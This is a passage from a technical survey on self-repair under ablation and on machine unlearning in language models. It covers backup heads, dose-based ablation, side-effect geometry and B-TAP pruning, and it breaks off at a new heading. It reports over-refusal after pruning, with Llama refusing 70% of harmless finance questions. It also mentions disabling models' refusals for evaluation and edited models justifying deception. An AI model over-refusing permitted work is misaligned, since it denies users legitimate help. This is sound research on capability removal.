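The best-known early case is the IOI task, where removing every name mover head barely hurt GPT-2 small. Wang and colleagues then repeated their search in the damaged model and picked out the eight heads that now had the most direct influence on the answer, which they called backup name movers. Before the removal, four of these heads already looked much like name movers, two attended equally to both names and copied them, and two favoured the giver's name.

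Later evidence suggests that these backup heads don't act only when other heads are removed. Rushing and Nanda saw them copying names on other text with nothing ablated. When they gave the backup heads the residual stream that the name movers normally read, which amounts to deleting everything in between, the backup heads began copying names. Plausibly, both groups respond to the same signal, which the name movers normally alter before the backup heads read it.

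Wang and colleagues guessed that the backups came from dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a network during training so that it learns to work without them. But in *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found compensation in Chinchilla 7B, a language model trained without dropout, so dropout isn't necessary for it.

"The Hydra Effect: Emergent Self-repair in Language Model Computations" used 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". The experiment replaced the output of a whole attention layer with its output on other prompts, and compared every layer's direct effect on the model's preferred answer before and after. In the paper's worked examples, the direct effect of one later attention layer rose, while most of the others hardly changed. The paper calls this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew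 new heads when someone cut one off.

Some of the compensation came from attention heads whose contributions grew, and some came from late MLP layers. These MLPs normally lower the logit of the model's preferred answer, and they lowered it less once the attention layer promoting that answer was removed. For ablations in the middle layers, the two effects together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Compensation tracked the size of the loss most closely for ablations at layer 23 of 32, where the size of the loss explained 92% of the variance in compensation. At that layer, nearly all of the compensation came from MLPs suppressing the answer less, rather than from replacement heads.

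### Measurements on ordinary text

Factual prompts and IOI sentences are narrow tests. Rushing and Nanda ran Pythia-1B on a million tokens of the Pile, the mixed collection of text used to train it, and ablated one attention head at a time. For many heads, the correct token's logit fell by less than the head's direct effect. The same pattern appeared in other model families, mostly in later layers.

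The repair was incomplete on average and varied widely. When the same head was ablated, the model might recover almost none of the resulting loss on one token and more than all of it on another, where ablation therefore improved the prediction. Rushing and Nanda concluded that a single clean explanation was unlikely and identified two partial causes.

One cause is LayerNorm, the rescaling step mentioned above, which divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head usually shrinks the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything left in the stream counts for more. If the head is in the last layer and nothing else can react, then

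$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

where $S$ and $S'$ are the divisors before and after ablation. Take a logit of 15, a head with a direct effect of 0.5, and a ratio $S/S'$ of 1.02. The first term adds 0.30 and the second subtracts 0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21. The formula for self-repair gives 0.29, more than half the head's effect, although no other component has changed at all.

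For one head in Pythia-160M, the ratio exceeded 1 on 91% of the tokens where the head mattered most under resample ablation, and on all of them under zero ablation. Across many layers, LayerNorm made up for around 30% of a head's direct effect, though Rushing and Nanda treat this as a rough indication because they had to cap extreme values. This kind of repair is mostly harmless for someone removing a capability, because it scales all the logits together and so doesn't by itself change which answer ranks highest.

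The other cause is anti-erasure. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to a logit and a later neuron responds to the head by subtracting 0.7. Deleting the head also stops the subtraction, so the logit falls by 0.3, which is all the pair contributed, but the formula gives 0.7 of self-repair.

Rushing and Nanda found that a few neurons often did much of the compensating. When they ablated one late head in Llama-7B, the most responsive of the 11,008 neurons in the final MLP layer made up for at least 10% of the head's effect in over 40% of cases. But which neurons responded most varied with the prompt. In a similar test on Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most responsive on more than 16% of tokens, so a developer couldn't prepare a short, fixed list of the compensating neurons.

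### Ablation as a dose

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that the irregular results have a common explanation: most apparent repair is the release of opposition already present in the intact model. An ordinary ablation can't test this because it gives only two points, one before and one after. Those points are equally consistent with a component that switches on when another fails and one that always responds in proportion to its input. The researchers therefore varied the strength of the ablation.

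Researchers asked four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether short statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact asserted. They measured performance as the margin between the logits for the right and wrong verdicts. In each model, they found one or two MLP neurons that carried much of the signal. Replacing these neurons' activations with those from the partner statement cut the margin by 53% to 57%.

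Let a core neuron's value be $a$ on a statement and $a'$ on its partner, with midpoint $m = (a+a')/2$ and contrast $\Delta = a' - a$. The dose λ sets the neuron to

$$a(\lambda) = m - \frac{\lambda}{2}\Delta$$

A dose of +1 leaves the neuron's value unchanged, and a dose of −1 replaces it with the partner's value. A dose of 0 sets it to the midpoint, where it carries no information about which statement the model is reading. Solving the formula for the dose gives $\lambda(v) = 2(m-v)/\Delta$ for any replacement value $v$.

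Suppose the neuron's value is 8 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner. Zero ablation then delivers a dose of about −1.7 on the true statement, which overshoots the partner's value, and +1.7 on the false one, which exaggerates the signal. If the values were 5.5 and 4.5, the doses would be −10 and +10. The dose from mean ablation averages near 0 over a balanced set, but it reached 5.1 in size on a single pair in the study. Resampling from the same balanced set either changes little or swaps the signal, depending on the draw. So researchers who thought they were deleting a neuron were giving it a different dose on every prompt. Ahmad and colleagues argue that this explains variation that earlier work attributed to noise, although they didn't rerun the Pythia experiments.

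They then measured what each later component $r$ contributed at each dose. To do so, they replaced its activation with the one from the partner statement, taken from a model with the same size of dose, and recorded how much the margin fell. A positive contribution supports the right verdict and a negative one opposes it. Their dose law says that the contribution follows a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda$$

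The term $\text{own}_r$ is what the component contributes when the core carries no information. The slope $\gamma_r$ measures how strongly the core's signal affects the verdict through that component, and in which direction. A component with a positive slope is called a relay, and one with a negative slope is called a counterweight.

A neuron that acts as a counterweight to the core can be mistaken for a backup, as one neuron in Qwen2.5-7B shows. Its fitted line has an own term of −1.79 and a slope of −1.16, so its predicted contribution is −2.95 in the intact model, −1.79 with the core neutral, and −0.63 with the core swapped. The measured contributions were about −2.87 in the intact model and −0.50 with the core swapped. An ablation that neutralised the core would show an improvement of 1.16, which would look like compensation even though the neuron works against the right verdict in all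 three conditions.

### How far the dose law reaches

The researchers used the weights to choose candidate components whose output raised or lowered words such as "true" and "false", and fixed the list before running any doses. The core could influence 81 of these components, and 68 of those had a slope reliably different from zero, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. The ratio of counterweights to relays describes only the components selected this way, not networks in general.

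Lines fitted at doses of +1, 0 and −1 explained 65% to 91% of the variance at +½ and −½, depending on the model. Components that the weights tied more closely to the core tended to have steeper slopes, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82. The models responded the same way before instruction tuning. LayerNorm explained at most 4.5% of the change in the three components for which the researchers calculated its effect.

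They also used the IOI task again, applying doses to two of the name movers in GPT-2 small. Seven of the ten later heads they tested followed the law, all with negative slopes, and five of those seven were backup name movers. The steepest slope, seven times the next steepest, belonged to a head that earlier research had identified as suppressing the correct name.

This is good evidence that many components respond to the core gradually rather than switching on at a threshold, but weaker evidence that the response follows a straight line. The half doses lie between the doses used for fitting, and a curve with a squared term fitted them about six times better by the paper's own error measure, although the curvature was small. Beyond the natural range of values, the response flattens and the law no longer holds. The IOI result is also somewhat fragile, since leaving out the intact measurement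 removes two heads from the list and adds one that the name movers cannot influence.

A bigger problem for the paper's argument is that a negative slope doesn't by itself mean opposition. One Mistral neuron has an own term of +0.095 and a slope of −0.093. By the fitted line, it contributes almost nothing in the intact model and +0.095 once the core is neutral. It counts as a counterweight, but it acts as a small backup that supplies evidence from elsewhere when the core stops. Several other counterweights in the table of fits also have positive own terms. The five backup heads in GPT-2 small may be similar, because their slopes alone don't show that they opposed the right name before the ablation.

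Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not rule out a truly dormant component, one with no coupling to the core until an ablation activates it. They studied only one verdict, a single token long, and they only conjecture that their findings extend to unlearning. Their claim that repair has one explanation goes further than the evidence, but they have shown that a large self-repair score does not necessarily mean that anything has taken over the removed part's function.

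### Telling a second route from a backup or a counterweight

In this invented example, only components A and B affect the right answer's lead over the wrong ones, and A always adds 2.0 to that lead when present. The cases differ only in what B does.

| B is | B's contribution, intact | Lead, intact | Lead without A | Self-repair | Lead without B | Lead without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
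| A second route, always active | +1.4 | 3.4 | 1.4 | 0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| A dormant backup | 0 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 0 |
| A counterweight | −1.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 0 |

Removing A lowers the lead by 0.6 in both the dormant backup and counterweight cases, and the formula gives 70% self-repair in both. Yet the model keeps most of the capability when it has the backup and loses all of it when it has the counterweight. Readers therefore can't use either the fall in the lead or the self-repair score to tell how much the model can still do, which is what matters.

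A second route that is always active produces no self-repair, because B does the same thing before and after the ablation. A low self-repair score therefore doesn't show that one ablation was enough. All four true/false models, for example, still favoured the right verdict on average when the core was swapped to the opposite signal, so much of their evidence was arriving by other paths. An active route can be detected in the intact model, because removing B alone lowers the lead, unless the two routes feed an OR gate.

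A dormant backup, B, is harder to find because removing it from the intact model has no effect. A search of the intact model will therefore miss it, so the developer has to search again after removing A.

If B is a counterweight to A, ablating A alone may well be enough, and deleting B as well is a mistake. Deleting B does not reduce the capability, may damage other behaviour, and removes a restraint on A. If later training restored A, the lead would be 2.0 instead of the original 0.6. The same concern applies to Gao and Gao's brake heads, since removing only those heads made the model better at the task.

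### Ablating a second set after the first

Developers can check for compensation by ablating in rounds. After removing the first set of components, the developer measures what the model can still do on prompts that weren't used in the search. The developer then repeats the search in the damaged model, removes whatever now supports the capability, and measures again. Wang and colleagues found the backup name movers by repeating the search in this way. Ahmad and colleagues mention concurrent research by Gong and colleagues that finds backups by looking for components whose removal has a larger effect once the main set is gone.

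An increase of that kind doesn't identify a backup on its own. In the table, removing the dormant backup has no effect on the lead at first, but lowers it by 1.4 once A has been removed. Removing the counterweight raises the lead by 1.4 at first and has no effect once A has been removed. The increase is 1.4 in both cases, but only the backup needs deleting. So the developer has to record the effect of removing B both from the intact model and from the model without A, and use the second figure to decide whether to delete B.

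A damaged model may also be fragile, so that removing almost anything more makes it worse. Removing as many random components as there are in the second set gives a baseline for this. The replacement value should stay the same across all comparisons because it can greatly alter both LayerNorm and the dose.

The components found in the second round depend on how much the first removed. Gemma-2-9B has two core neurons, and Ahmad and colleagues followed 12 components that opposed the right verdict in the intact model. At a dose of −3, well outside the natural range, changing either core neuron alone made 3 of the 12 support the right verdict, while changing both made 10 support it. A developer who had found only one core neuron would therefore have seen few of the components that respond when both are changed, which is a reason to search again whenever the ablated set grows.

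Incomplete repair makes important components easier to find, because removing one usually leaves some drop in performance that the search can detect. But McGrath and colleagues warn that important components may be the ones most robust to ablation, so a small drop is a poor reason to rule a component out. Even when another round of searching finds nothing, that result applies only to the prompts tested and the current weights. Checking whether further training restores the capability requires a separate test.

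## How removing one capability damages others

A developer who searches again after each ablation finds more routes to disable, but each additional component or weight they change may also support another capability worth keeping. For small weight changes, the developer can use calculus to roughly predict the damage.

### A first-order account of side effects

Let $w$ be the model's weights and $L_r(w)$ its loss (prediction error) on retained data. The gradient $g_r$ has one entry per weight, which gives how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. Suppose an unlearning method takes a small step from $w$ to $w - \eta u$, where $u$ is a direction and $\eta$ is the step size. Multiplying each weight's change by its entry in the gradient and adding up the results gives

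$$L_r(w - \eta u) - L_r(w) \approx -\eta\, g_r \cdot u$$

The dot is the inner product, which multiplies matching entries and adds the products. The formula ignores curvature, whose effect grows with $\eta^2$, so it is reliable only for small steps.

Gradient ascent, the simplest unlearning method, moves the weights along the gradient of the forget loss, so $u = -g_f$. This raises the forget loss by about $\eta\, g_f \cdot g_f$ and changes the retain loss by about $\eta\, g_r \cdot g_f$.

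Suppose a model has two weights and a forget gradient of (4, 3). Gradient ascent with a step size of 0.01 raises the forget loss by 0.01 × (16 + 9) = 0.25. If the retain gradient is (3, 4), which points in much the same direction, the retain loss rises by 0.01 × (12 + 12) = 0.24, so the step damages what the model should keep almost as much as what it should lose. If the retain gradient is (−3, 4), at right angles to the forget gradient, the retain loss changes by 0.01 × (−12 + 12) = 0. The retained data depends on both weights, but the effects of changing them cancel. Two capabilities can therefore share every weight without interfering, provided they respond to different combinations of weight changes.

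The developer can instead step in a direction that leaves the retain loss unchanged to first order. In the first case, subtracting the part of the forget gradient (4, 3) that lies along the retain gradient (3, 4) leaves (1.12, −0.84), which is at right angles to the retain gradient. *Retain-Neutral Surrogates for Min-Max Unlearning* (2026) builds its updates from steps of this kind. However, such a step has to be about 0.18 long to raise the forget loss by 0.25, compared with 0.05 for plain gradient ascent.

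Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Can It Be?*, work out the best available compromise. They require the forget loss to rise by at least $Q$, limit the step's length to $R$ so that the approximation stays accurate, and minimise the rise in the retain loss. Unless the two goals already agree, the minimum is

$$\frac{(g_r \cdot g_f)\,Q}{\|g_f\|^2} - \|g_{r\perp}\|\sqrt{R^2 - \frac{Q^2}{\|g_f\|^2}}$$

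where $g_{r\perp}$ is the part of the retain gradient at right angles to the forget gradient. In the example with shared directions, forgetting by 0.25 costs at least 0.24 if the step can be 0.05 long, about 0.12 if it can be 0.10 long, and nothing if it can be 0.18 long. When the formula gives a positive number, damage is unavoidable for that step, and the developer can calculate this before taking it. But the free option requires a step about 3.6 times as long as plain gradient ascent's, which makes the neglected curvature term roughly 13 times as large if the curvature is similar in both directions. The cost may therefore reappear where the formula can't predict it.

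*Spectral Saliency for Machine Unlearning* (2026) splits the update to a weight matrix into separate directions and shows that, along any direction where the forget and retain gradients strongly conflict, improving one objective worsens the other. A method confined to a single such direction can't avoid this trade-off.

The retain gradient is also an average, so a step that looks harmless can still damage some of the retained data. Suppose half the retained data is adjacent to the target and has gradient (3, 4), while the other half has gradient (−9, 4). Their average is (−3, 4), as in the harmless case above, but the same step raises the loss on the adjacent half by 0.24 and lowers it on the other half by 0.24. *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (2026) therefore gives adjacent data its own loss, separate from the rest of the retained data.

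### Damage from forgetting too hard

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (*Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, 2025) tracked these inner products while using gradient ascent to remove invented facts from Llama-2-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights. Over about 60 steps, the inner product for the forget data fell from near zero to about −350,000, where a negative value means harm. The inner product for other data fell along a similar course to a similar size, so the model was losing general ability about as fast as it was losing the targeted facts.

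The method itself, rather than overlap between the two kinds of data, caused part of the harm. Gradient ascent lowers the logarithm of each token's probability $p$, and the gradient of $\log p$ is the gradient of $p$ divided by $p$. That division doubles the push on a token with probability 0.5 and multiplies it by 1,000 for a token with probability 0.001, so the method pushes hardest on tokens the model has already forgotten. Wang, Zhou and colleagues corrected this by multiplying each token's term by a power of its probability, which they call weighted gradient ascent (WGA). The harm to performance on other data was then much smaller than the effect on the forget data. They liken the correction to stopping early, and found that even plain gradient ascent did more good than harm if it stopped soon enough.

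### A controlled test of entanglement

If shared directions cause damage, the same unlearning method should do less harm to a model in which the two kinds of knowledge are further apart. Earlier studies varied only the data or the algorithm, but *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* kept both fixed and varied the model.

The researchers trained six models with 254 million weights each on English Wikipedia, treating biology articles, about 3.7% of the text, as the forget data. They used Selective Gradient Masking, which directs what a model learns from biology articles into a small set of weights. The six models were trained with masking for 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the training steps, respectively. By all three distance measures used, more masking increased the separation between a model's activations on biology text and on other text. However, most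 of the increase came between 40% and 60%, so the six models form two clusters instead of being evenly spaced.

They then unlearned biology from each model with WGA, RMU and weight divergence regularization (WDR), which trains on retained text while pushing the weights away from their starting values. They compared the models when the loss on biology text had risen by 0.4, which makes each correct token about a third less probable on average. The adjacent text, which they used only for measurement, covered medicine, chemistry and earth science.

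| Method | Cost on retained text, most separated models against the ordinary one | Cost on adjacent text |
|---|---|---|
| WGA | About 4 times lower | About 4 times lower |
| WDR | About 1.3 times lower, with overlapping error ranges | Same ordering, with overlapping error ranges |
| RMU | About 4 times lower | No clear ordering |

The WGA result is the most convincing because the models separate into the same two clusters as in the activation measurements. RMU did about a hundredth as much damage as WDR, so its fourfold difference is between two small numbers, and the model with 20% masking did about as well as the most separated ones. RMU's damage to adjacent text may have been too small to rank the models.

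The researchers acknowledge that they couldn't change entanglement alone, since a different training procedure may alter other properties of a model. For example, the masking also concentrates biology knowledge in a few weights, and this localization might itself make the knowledge easier to unlearn. They repeated the unlearning runs with five random seeds but trained only one model at each level of masking. The experiment is still better evidence than the earlier correlations, and it supports the direction of the effect more than its size.

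Entanglement might also set a minimum amount of damage that no method can avoid. Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, prove a bound of this kind for image diffusion models, which generate pictures from text, and not for language models:

$$\gamma \geq \frac{\kappa(1-\varepsilon)}{L}$$

Here $\gamma$ is the average shift in the model's activations on other concepts, $\kappa$ is the share of the target concept's activation region that other concepts also occupy, and $\varepsilon$ is the highest probability that the target still appears in a picture. The proof assumes that a constant $L$ limits how quickly the content of the pictures can change as activations move, and that erasing a concept moves all of its activations by some minimum distance. In tests of thirteen methods on Stable Diffusion v1.4, none averaged both above 90% on removal and above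 80% on preserving neighbouring concepts. Language models may face a similar trade-off, but this proof doesn't establish it.

### Why forgetting Paris disturbs Madrid

Training a model to stop completing "The capital of France is" with "Paris" may remove the fact, the meaning of "capital", or the habit of answering after "is". To measure how far such an update spreads in Llama-3.2-1B, Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, compared the weight update for the Paris fact with the updates for other facts. They used cosine similarity, which is the inner product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths.

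The update for "The capital of Spain is Madrid" was 84% similar to the English update for the Paris fact. The update for the Paris fact in Russian was only 16% similar, and the one in Portuguese 4%. Updates for unrelated facts, such as which element salt contains, were around 10% similar. An update meant to remove one fact would therefore disturb a different fact in English far more than it would remove the same fact in another language.

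The structure of the update explains most of this. For a single token, the gradient of an MLP weight matrix is the product of two vectors, the activation $a$ that enters the matrix and the error signal $\delta$ that training sends back to its output. For two facts, the inner product of the gradients is then

$$(a_1 \cdot a_2)(\delta_1 \cdot \delta_2)$$

The sentences about France and Spain have nearly the same form, so their activations are nearly the same, and their error signals are also similar, though less so. The damage spreads from one to the other because both similarities are large. It would not spread if either similarity were zero.

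Suppose the activation is (10, 1, 0) for France and (10, 0, 1) for Spain, where the first entry means "a capital city comes next". Their cosine similarity is 0.99 because they share that large first entry. If the method sets the entry to zero before computing the update for France, it uses (0, 1, 0), whose inner product with Spain's activation is zero.

Real models don't keep shared content in one tidy entry, so CIR looks for shared directions. It collects the activations entering each MLP on the forget text and computes their mean and their principal components, the directions along which they vary most. It then removes the mean direction and the first 24 components:

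$$a' = a - (a \cdot \hat{m})\,\hat{m}, \qquad a_{\text{pure}} = a' - \sum_{i=1}^{24}(a' \cdot p_i)\,p_i$$

Here $\hat{m}$ is the mean scaled to length 1 and $p_i$ is the $i$-th component. CIR does the same to the error signals with 36 components, then multiplies the two cleaned vectors to get the weight update. It recomputes the components after each pass through the forget text. The training objective pushes each MLP's output on forget text away from its original value.

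Choosing which individual weights to update is a more obvious way to limit side effects, but it worked less well. Sondej and Yang used the fact that Rome is the capital of Italy to predict which weights would disturb the fact about Madrid. The predictions were imperfect for individual weights because the damage ran along whole rows and columns of the matrix. Filtering whole rows and columns reduced the disturbance to the Madrid fact from 33% to 5% of the effect on a paraphrase of the Paris fact.

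In their main test, Sondej and Yang removed biological and cybersecurity facts from Llama-3.1-8B, using questions from WMDP. They report that CIR disrupted general performance 30 times less than the other methods, but this figure comes from their stopping rules. They stopped CIR once the loss on Wikipedia text had risen by 0.1% and the other methods once it had risen by 3%, so the figure doesn't compare damage at equal forgetting. The more useful result is that none of the other methods lowered accuracy on the WMDP questions by more than 1 percentage point when they were also stopped at 0.1%. The facts CIR removed were also harder to recover through later training.

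These figures cover general Wikipedia text, not adjacent subjects such as ordinary virology. CIR also assumes that common directions are irrelevant to the target. That is reasonable for isolated facts, but Sondej and Yang expect it to fail for tendencies such as deceptiveness, whose representations are common across ordinary text. The assumption may hold only partly for a field of knowledge, because its central concepts recur throughout the forget data and CIR would protect them from removal.

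The choice of forget text also affects how much a model's other capabilities are disrupted. Sondej and Yang used three short sentences per fact and found that leaving out unnecessary words greatly reduced disruption. Existing forget sets on biology and cybersecurity consist mostly of harmless text, so a method that trains on them is partly unlearning things the developer wants to keep.

### Which facts survive

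Entanglement also affects how completely the target itself disappears. In *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, Shah, Hu and Le (2025) tested four models with 2.7 to 13 billion weights on facts about Harry Potter and US senators. For each subject, they built a graph linking people, places and things that the source texts mention together. A question got a higher entanglement score if it named more entities and they were closer to the graph's central figures. This score describes the text and the question, so it is only a stand-in for what the model's representations share.

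| Model | Correlation between a question's score and correct recall |
|---|---|
| Before unlearning | +0.39 to +0.51 |
| After WHP | +0.16 to +0.33 |
| After GA+KL | −0.14 to −0.25 |

WHP, named after the paper *Who's Harry Potter?*, trains the model to continue forget prompts with generic text. GA+KL combines gradient ascent on the forget data with a penalty for changing the model's outputs on retained data. Well-connected facts were the most likely to survive WHP and the least likely to survive GA+KL. This reversal appeared in all eight combinations of model and subject.

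Shah and colleagues' explanation is that WHP covers up the answer without attacking the fact, so questions with many connections can still reach it. Gradient ascent attacks the weights behind the fact, and a well-connected fact shares those weights with many other forget facts. The first-order formula gives the same prediction. If the method steps along the sum of all the forget gradients, the loss on fact $i$ rises by about

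$$\eta\left(g_i \cdot g_i + \sum_{j \neq i} g_i \cdot g_j\right)$$

Only the first term applies to an isolated fact. A fact whose gradient points the same way as many others also gets their contributions, so forgetting those facts helps to remove it. But WHP also changes the weights by gradient steps, so the formula alone doesn't explain why WHP's correlation stays positive.

To test for causation, the researchers reworded questions to raise or lower their scores. Raising low scores increased average recall from 0.11 to 0.69 after WHP and reduced it from 0.13 to 0.04 after GA+KL. Wording therefore affects recall, but the model's entanglement stayed the same throughout. Replacing "the legislation" with the name of a particular bill also gives the model a hint.

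Phrasing a question as a request from an authority produced the highest average scores, which should have lowered recall after GA+KL, but recall was 5 to 17 percentage points higher than for the plain question in all eight combinations. The correlations after unlearning are also weak, since even −0.25 accounts for only about 6% of the variation in recall. They are a reason to test both well-connected and isolated facts after unlearning, but they don't reliably predict which facts remain.

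### What average scores miss

A fixed benchmark hides losses in an average, and it covers only what someone decided in advance to measure. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) instead starts from the models' answers to look for side effects.

One method for finding how an altered model differs from the original sorts a large set of prompts into groups by meaning and has both models answer each prompt freely. For each group, a language model reads about 20 pairs of answers and proposes a difference between the two models. Another language model then reads the proposed difference and a new answer, without knowing which model wrote the answer, and scores how well it fits the description of each model. The proposal counts as validated only if the scores separate the two models by more than chance,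 after a correction for the number of proposals tested. In a test on a model with hidden instructions to adopt one of 36 personas, the method identified the persona in every run.

Researchers examined Llama-3-8B after ten successive edits with ROME, a method that rewrites individual facts by changing a weight matrix. The model's scores hardly changed on a standard test of its attitudes, which compares the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". In longer answers, however, the edited model drifted towards Belarus, Albania and the Soviet Union, and described entertainers as political figures. One of the edits had involved Tirana, the capital of Albania, so the edits probably affected unrelated answers. The edited model also seemed more willing to justify harm or deception. This finding is less certain because it comes from a language model's summary of many validated differences, and nobody tested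 the summary separately.

The other relevant case was a version of Llama-2-7B that had unlearned Harry Potter. The table gives the average number of validated differences over three runs.

| Prompts | Differences proposed | Validated after editing | Validated after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements about personality and values | 135 | 41 | 0 |
| Questions that invite common misconceptions | 15 | 12.7 | 0.7 |
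| Openings of factual passages to complete | 50 | 37.3 | 10 |

Testing only the first two sets of prompts would have suggested that unlearning had almost no side effects. But on the factual passages, the unlearned model more often left blanks, gave people the wrong roles or wrote something vague. The damage was mild. Given one answer from each model, someone using even the best validated description to tell which was which would be right only about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

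The method finds only differences that its prompts bring out, so a developer who has removed hazardous virology from a model would need to add many prompts on immunology, vaccines and ordinary microbiology. It can also miss rare failures because it samples typical answers, and even a validated description may contain wrong details. Its findings are most useful for deciding which abilities to test directly.

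## Narrow interventions: editing a small part of the model

The most direct way to limit side effects is to change very little of the model. Orgad and colleagues made several models much worse at writing harmful responses by setting only 5 to 10 weights in every million to zero. Whether such a small edit can work on other capabilities depends on how the model stores them and whether anyone can find the right weights.

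### Pruning one weight at a time

Their method, Behavior-Targeted Attribution and Pruning (B-TAP), starts from examples of the behaviour. The researchers collected 412 harmful requests, with answers from a copy of the model whose refusals they had disabled. They then gave each weight a score,

$$I(W_{ij}) = \mathbb{E}\left[W_{ij}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}}\right]$$

where $L$ is the model's loss on a harmful answer and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the examples. This is the first-order formula for side effects, applied to a single weight. Setting the weight to zero changes it by $-W_{ij}$, so the loss changes by about $-I(W_{ij})$. A weight of 0.5 with a gradient of −0.2 scores −0.1, so removing it should raise the loss by about 0.1 and make the harmful answer less likely. The weights to prune are therefore those with the most negative scores.

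The method keeps the sign of the score because a weight can also work against the harmful answer. For example, a weight of 0.5 with a gradient of +0.2 scores +0.1. Ranking by absolute size would select both this weight and one that scores −0.1, and by this estimate removing both would have no net effect.

Some of the weights on the list also matter for ordinary tasks. To find them, the researchers scored every weight again on 412 harmless instructions. This time they ignored the sign, because a weight with a large effect in either direction is risky to remove. They took the top weights on this second list off the first list, then set the weights left on the first list to zero. They tried many combinations of list lengths and preferred the one that kept the most accuracy on trivia questions while bringing harmfulness below a fixed threshold.

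An automatic classifier scored each response from 0 to 1 for how far it complied with the request and how specific its information was. The researchers tested the models under conditions that get around refusals, so that a refusal wouldn't be mistaken for a lost ability. In the hardest of the main tests, the average score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 150 new requests fell from 0.67 to 0.35. After pruning, Qwen2.5-14B scored 0.13 and Qwen2.5-32B still scored 0.46. Other reductions ranged from 82% to 95%, with a loss of at most 5 points on the trivia questions, but these figures are probably optimistic because they come from the requests that the researchers used for tuning. Pruned models that could no longer refuse often produced repetitive or incoherent text.

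Two controls support the choice of weights. Pruning a random set of the same size, drawn from the same matrices and with similar magnitudes, changed nothing. That is a weak control, because few individual weights matter in a model this large. Sparing the chosen weights and pruning the next-ranked ones instead also reduced harmfulness, but by less, and the gap was widest in the hardest test. So the ranking is informative, but the capability also uses weights beyond those that B-TAP removes.

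Pruning for one type of harm reduced harmful answers in almost all the others, even after the researchers removed every request that also belonged to the category they were going to test. Without this step, pruning for malware might have reduced privacy violations simply because some malware requests involve stealing personal data. The weights chosen for different harm types overlapped substantially but had almost no overlap with those chosen for trivia questions.

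Orgad and colleagues describe the pruned weights as necessary for the behaviour but not sufficient, since a model that keeps only those weights and zeroes the rest stops working altogether. "Necessary" is a little too strong, because the model still scores 0.35 or 0.46 after pruning. Pruning reduces the behaviour without eliminating it, and further training on harmful examples restored some of the lost ability.

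### Why alignment training makes the cut possible

The same method was much less effective on models that hadn't gone through alignment training, the stage in which developers teach a model to refuse harmful requests. When pruning was allowed to lower the score on the trivia questions by at most 5 points, it reduced harmfulness by 92% in the aligned version of Llama-3.1-8B and by 47% in the original.

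The results for OLMo-3-7B, an open model, are more detailed because its developers published versions from each stage of training. The table shows the largest reduction in harmfulness within the same 5-point limit. The second test adds a step that disables refusals, and the researchers ran it only on the versions trained to follow instructions.

| Stage of training | Reduction, refusals possible | Reduction, refusals disabled |
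|---|---|---|
| Initial pretraining | 37% | – |
| Second stage of pretraining | 46% | – |
| Training on long texts | 70% | – |
| Training on example answers | 82% | 38% |
| Training to prefer some answers to others | 98% | 83% |
| Reinforcement learning | 99% | 73% |

When the model has only been trained on example answers, pruning looks effective only while the model can still refuse, so most of the 82% seems to come from the pruned model refusing more. After the next training stage, pruning also damages the model's ability to write the harmful answer. Orgad and colleagues propose that alignment training first adds refusals and then concentrates some of the mechanism for producing harmful responses in a small set of weights.

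This explanation is plausible but not established. Each stage adds more training of every kind, and the researchers say that only a controlled experiment could separate the effect of alignment from the effects of the other training. Mistral-7B-Instruct fits the explanation. It had instruction training but no explicit safety training, and once its refusals were disabled, pruning within the same budget reduced its harmfulness by only 12%. Model size also matters, since among four Qwen models, B-TAP couldn't separate harmful responses from other abilities at 1.5 billion weights and separated them best at 14 and 32 billion.

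### What the pruning cost, and where it failed

Pruning lowered the scores of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B by about 4 points each on trivia questions and 4 to 5 points on a set of reasoning tests. Scores fell most on instruction following, partly because the pruned models refused too much. Pruning also made the Llama model worse at judging whether requests were harmful. It misclassified 32% of harmless requests as harmful, up from 2% before pruning.

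General benchmarks would miss some of this damage, so the researchers wrote harmless questions about personal finance, a subject in which models learn to refuse some requests, such as those about insider trading. Llama's refusal rate on the harmless questions rose from 2.3% to 70.1%. The two Qwen models still answered nearly all of them, but 73% and 46% of their answers now began with an apology. These side effects are at least predictable, because they occur on harmless questions in subjects where the model has learned to refuse some requests. A developer could list such subjects in advance and test them.

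The most important limit of the procedure is that it failed to isolate factual knowledge. The researchers scored weights on 1,000 trivia questions and pruned by the same rules. In all three models, the ability to write harmful responses fell roughly in proportion to trivia accuracy. Other abilities would have survived if factual recall had its own small set of weights, so the researchers take this as a sign that recalling facts relies on general language machinery.

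So B-TAP works on a behaviour that earlier training had already set apart, but it fails on knowledge, which is the harder part of removing a capability such as designing pathogens. The trivia test covers recall of every kind, though, so it doesn't show whether B-TAP would also fail on a single field such as virology, which could be easier to separate.

B-TAP's edit is also narrow only in the sense that it changes a tiny share of the weights. Those weights are spread across many layers, so a developer who looked for them in one place would miss most of them. The researchers tried pruning the chosen weights only within a run of neighbouring layers. In Llama, pruning them in half the layers matched the full effect, but the best quarter they tried left harmfulness at 0.61, almost unchanged. In the Qwen models, even half the layers weren't enough. Refusal, by comparison, depended on only five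 to seven neighbouring layers.

### Splitting a weight matrix into parts

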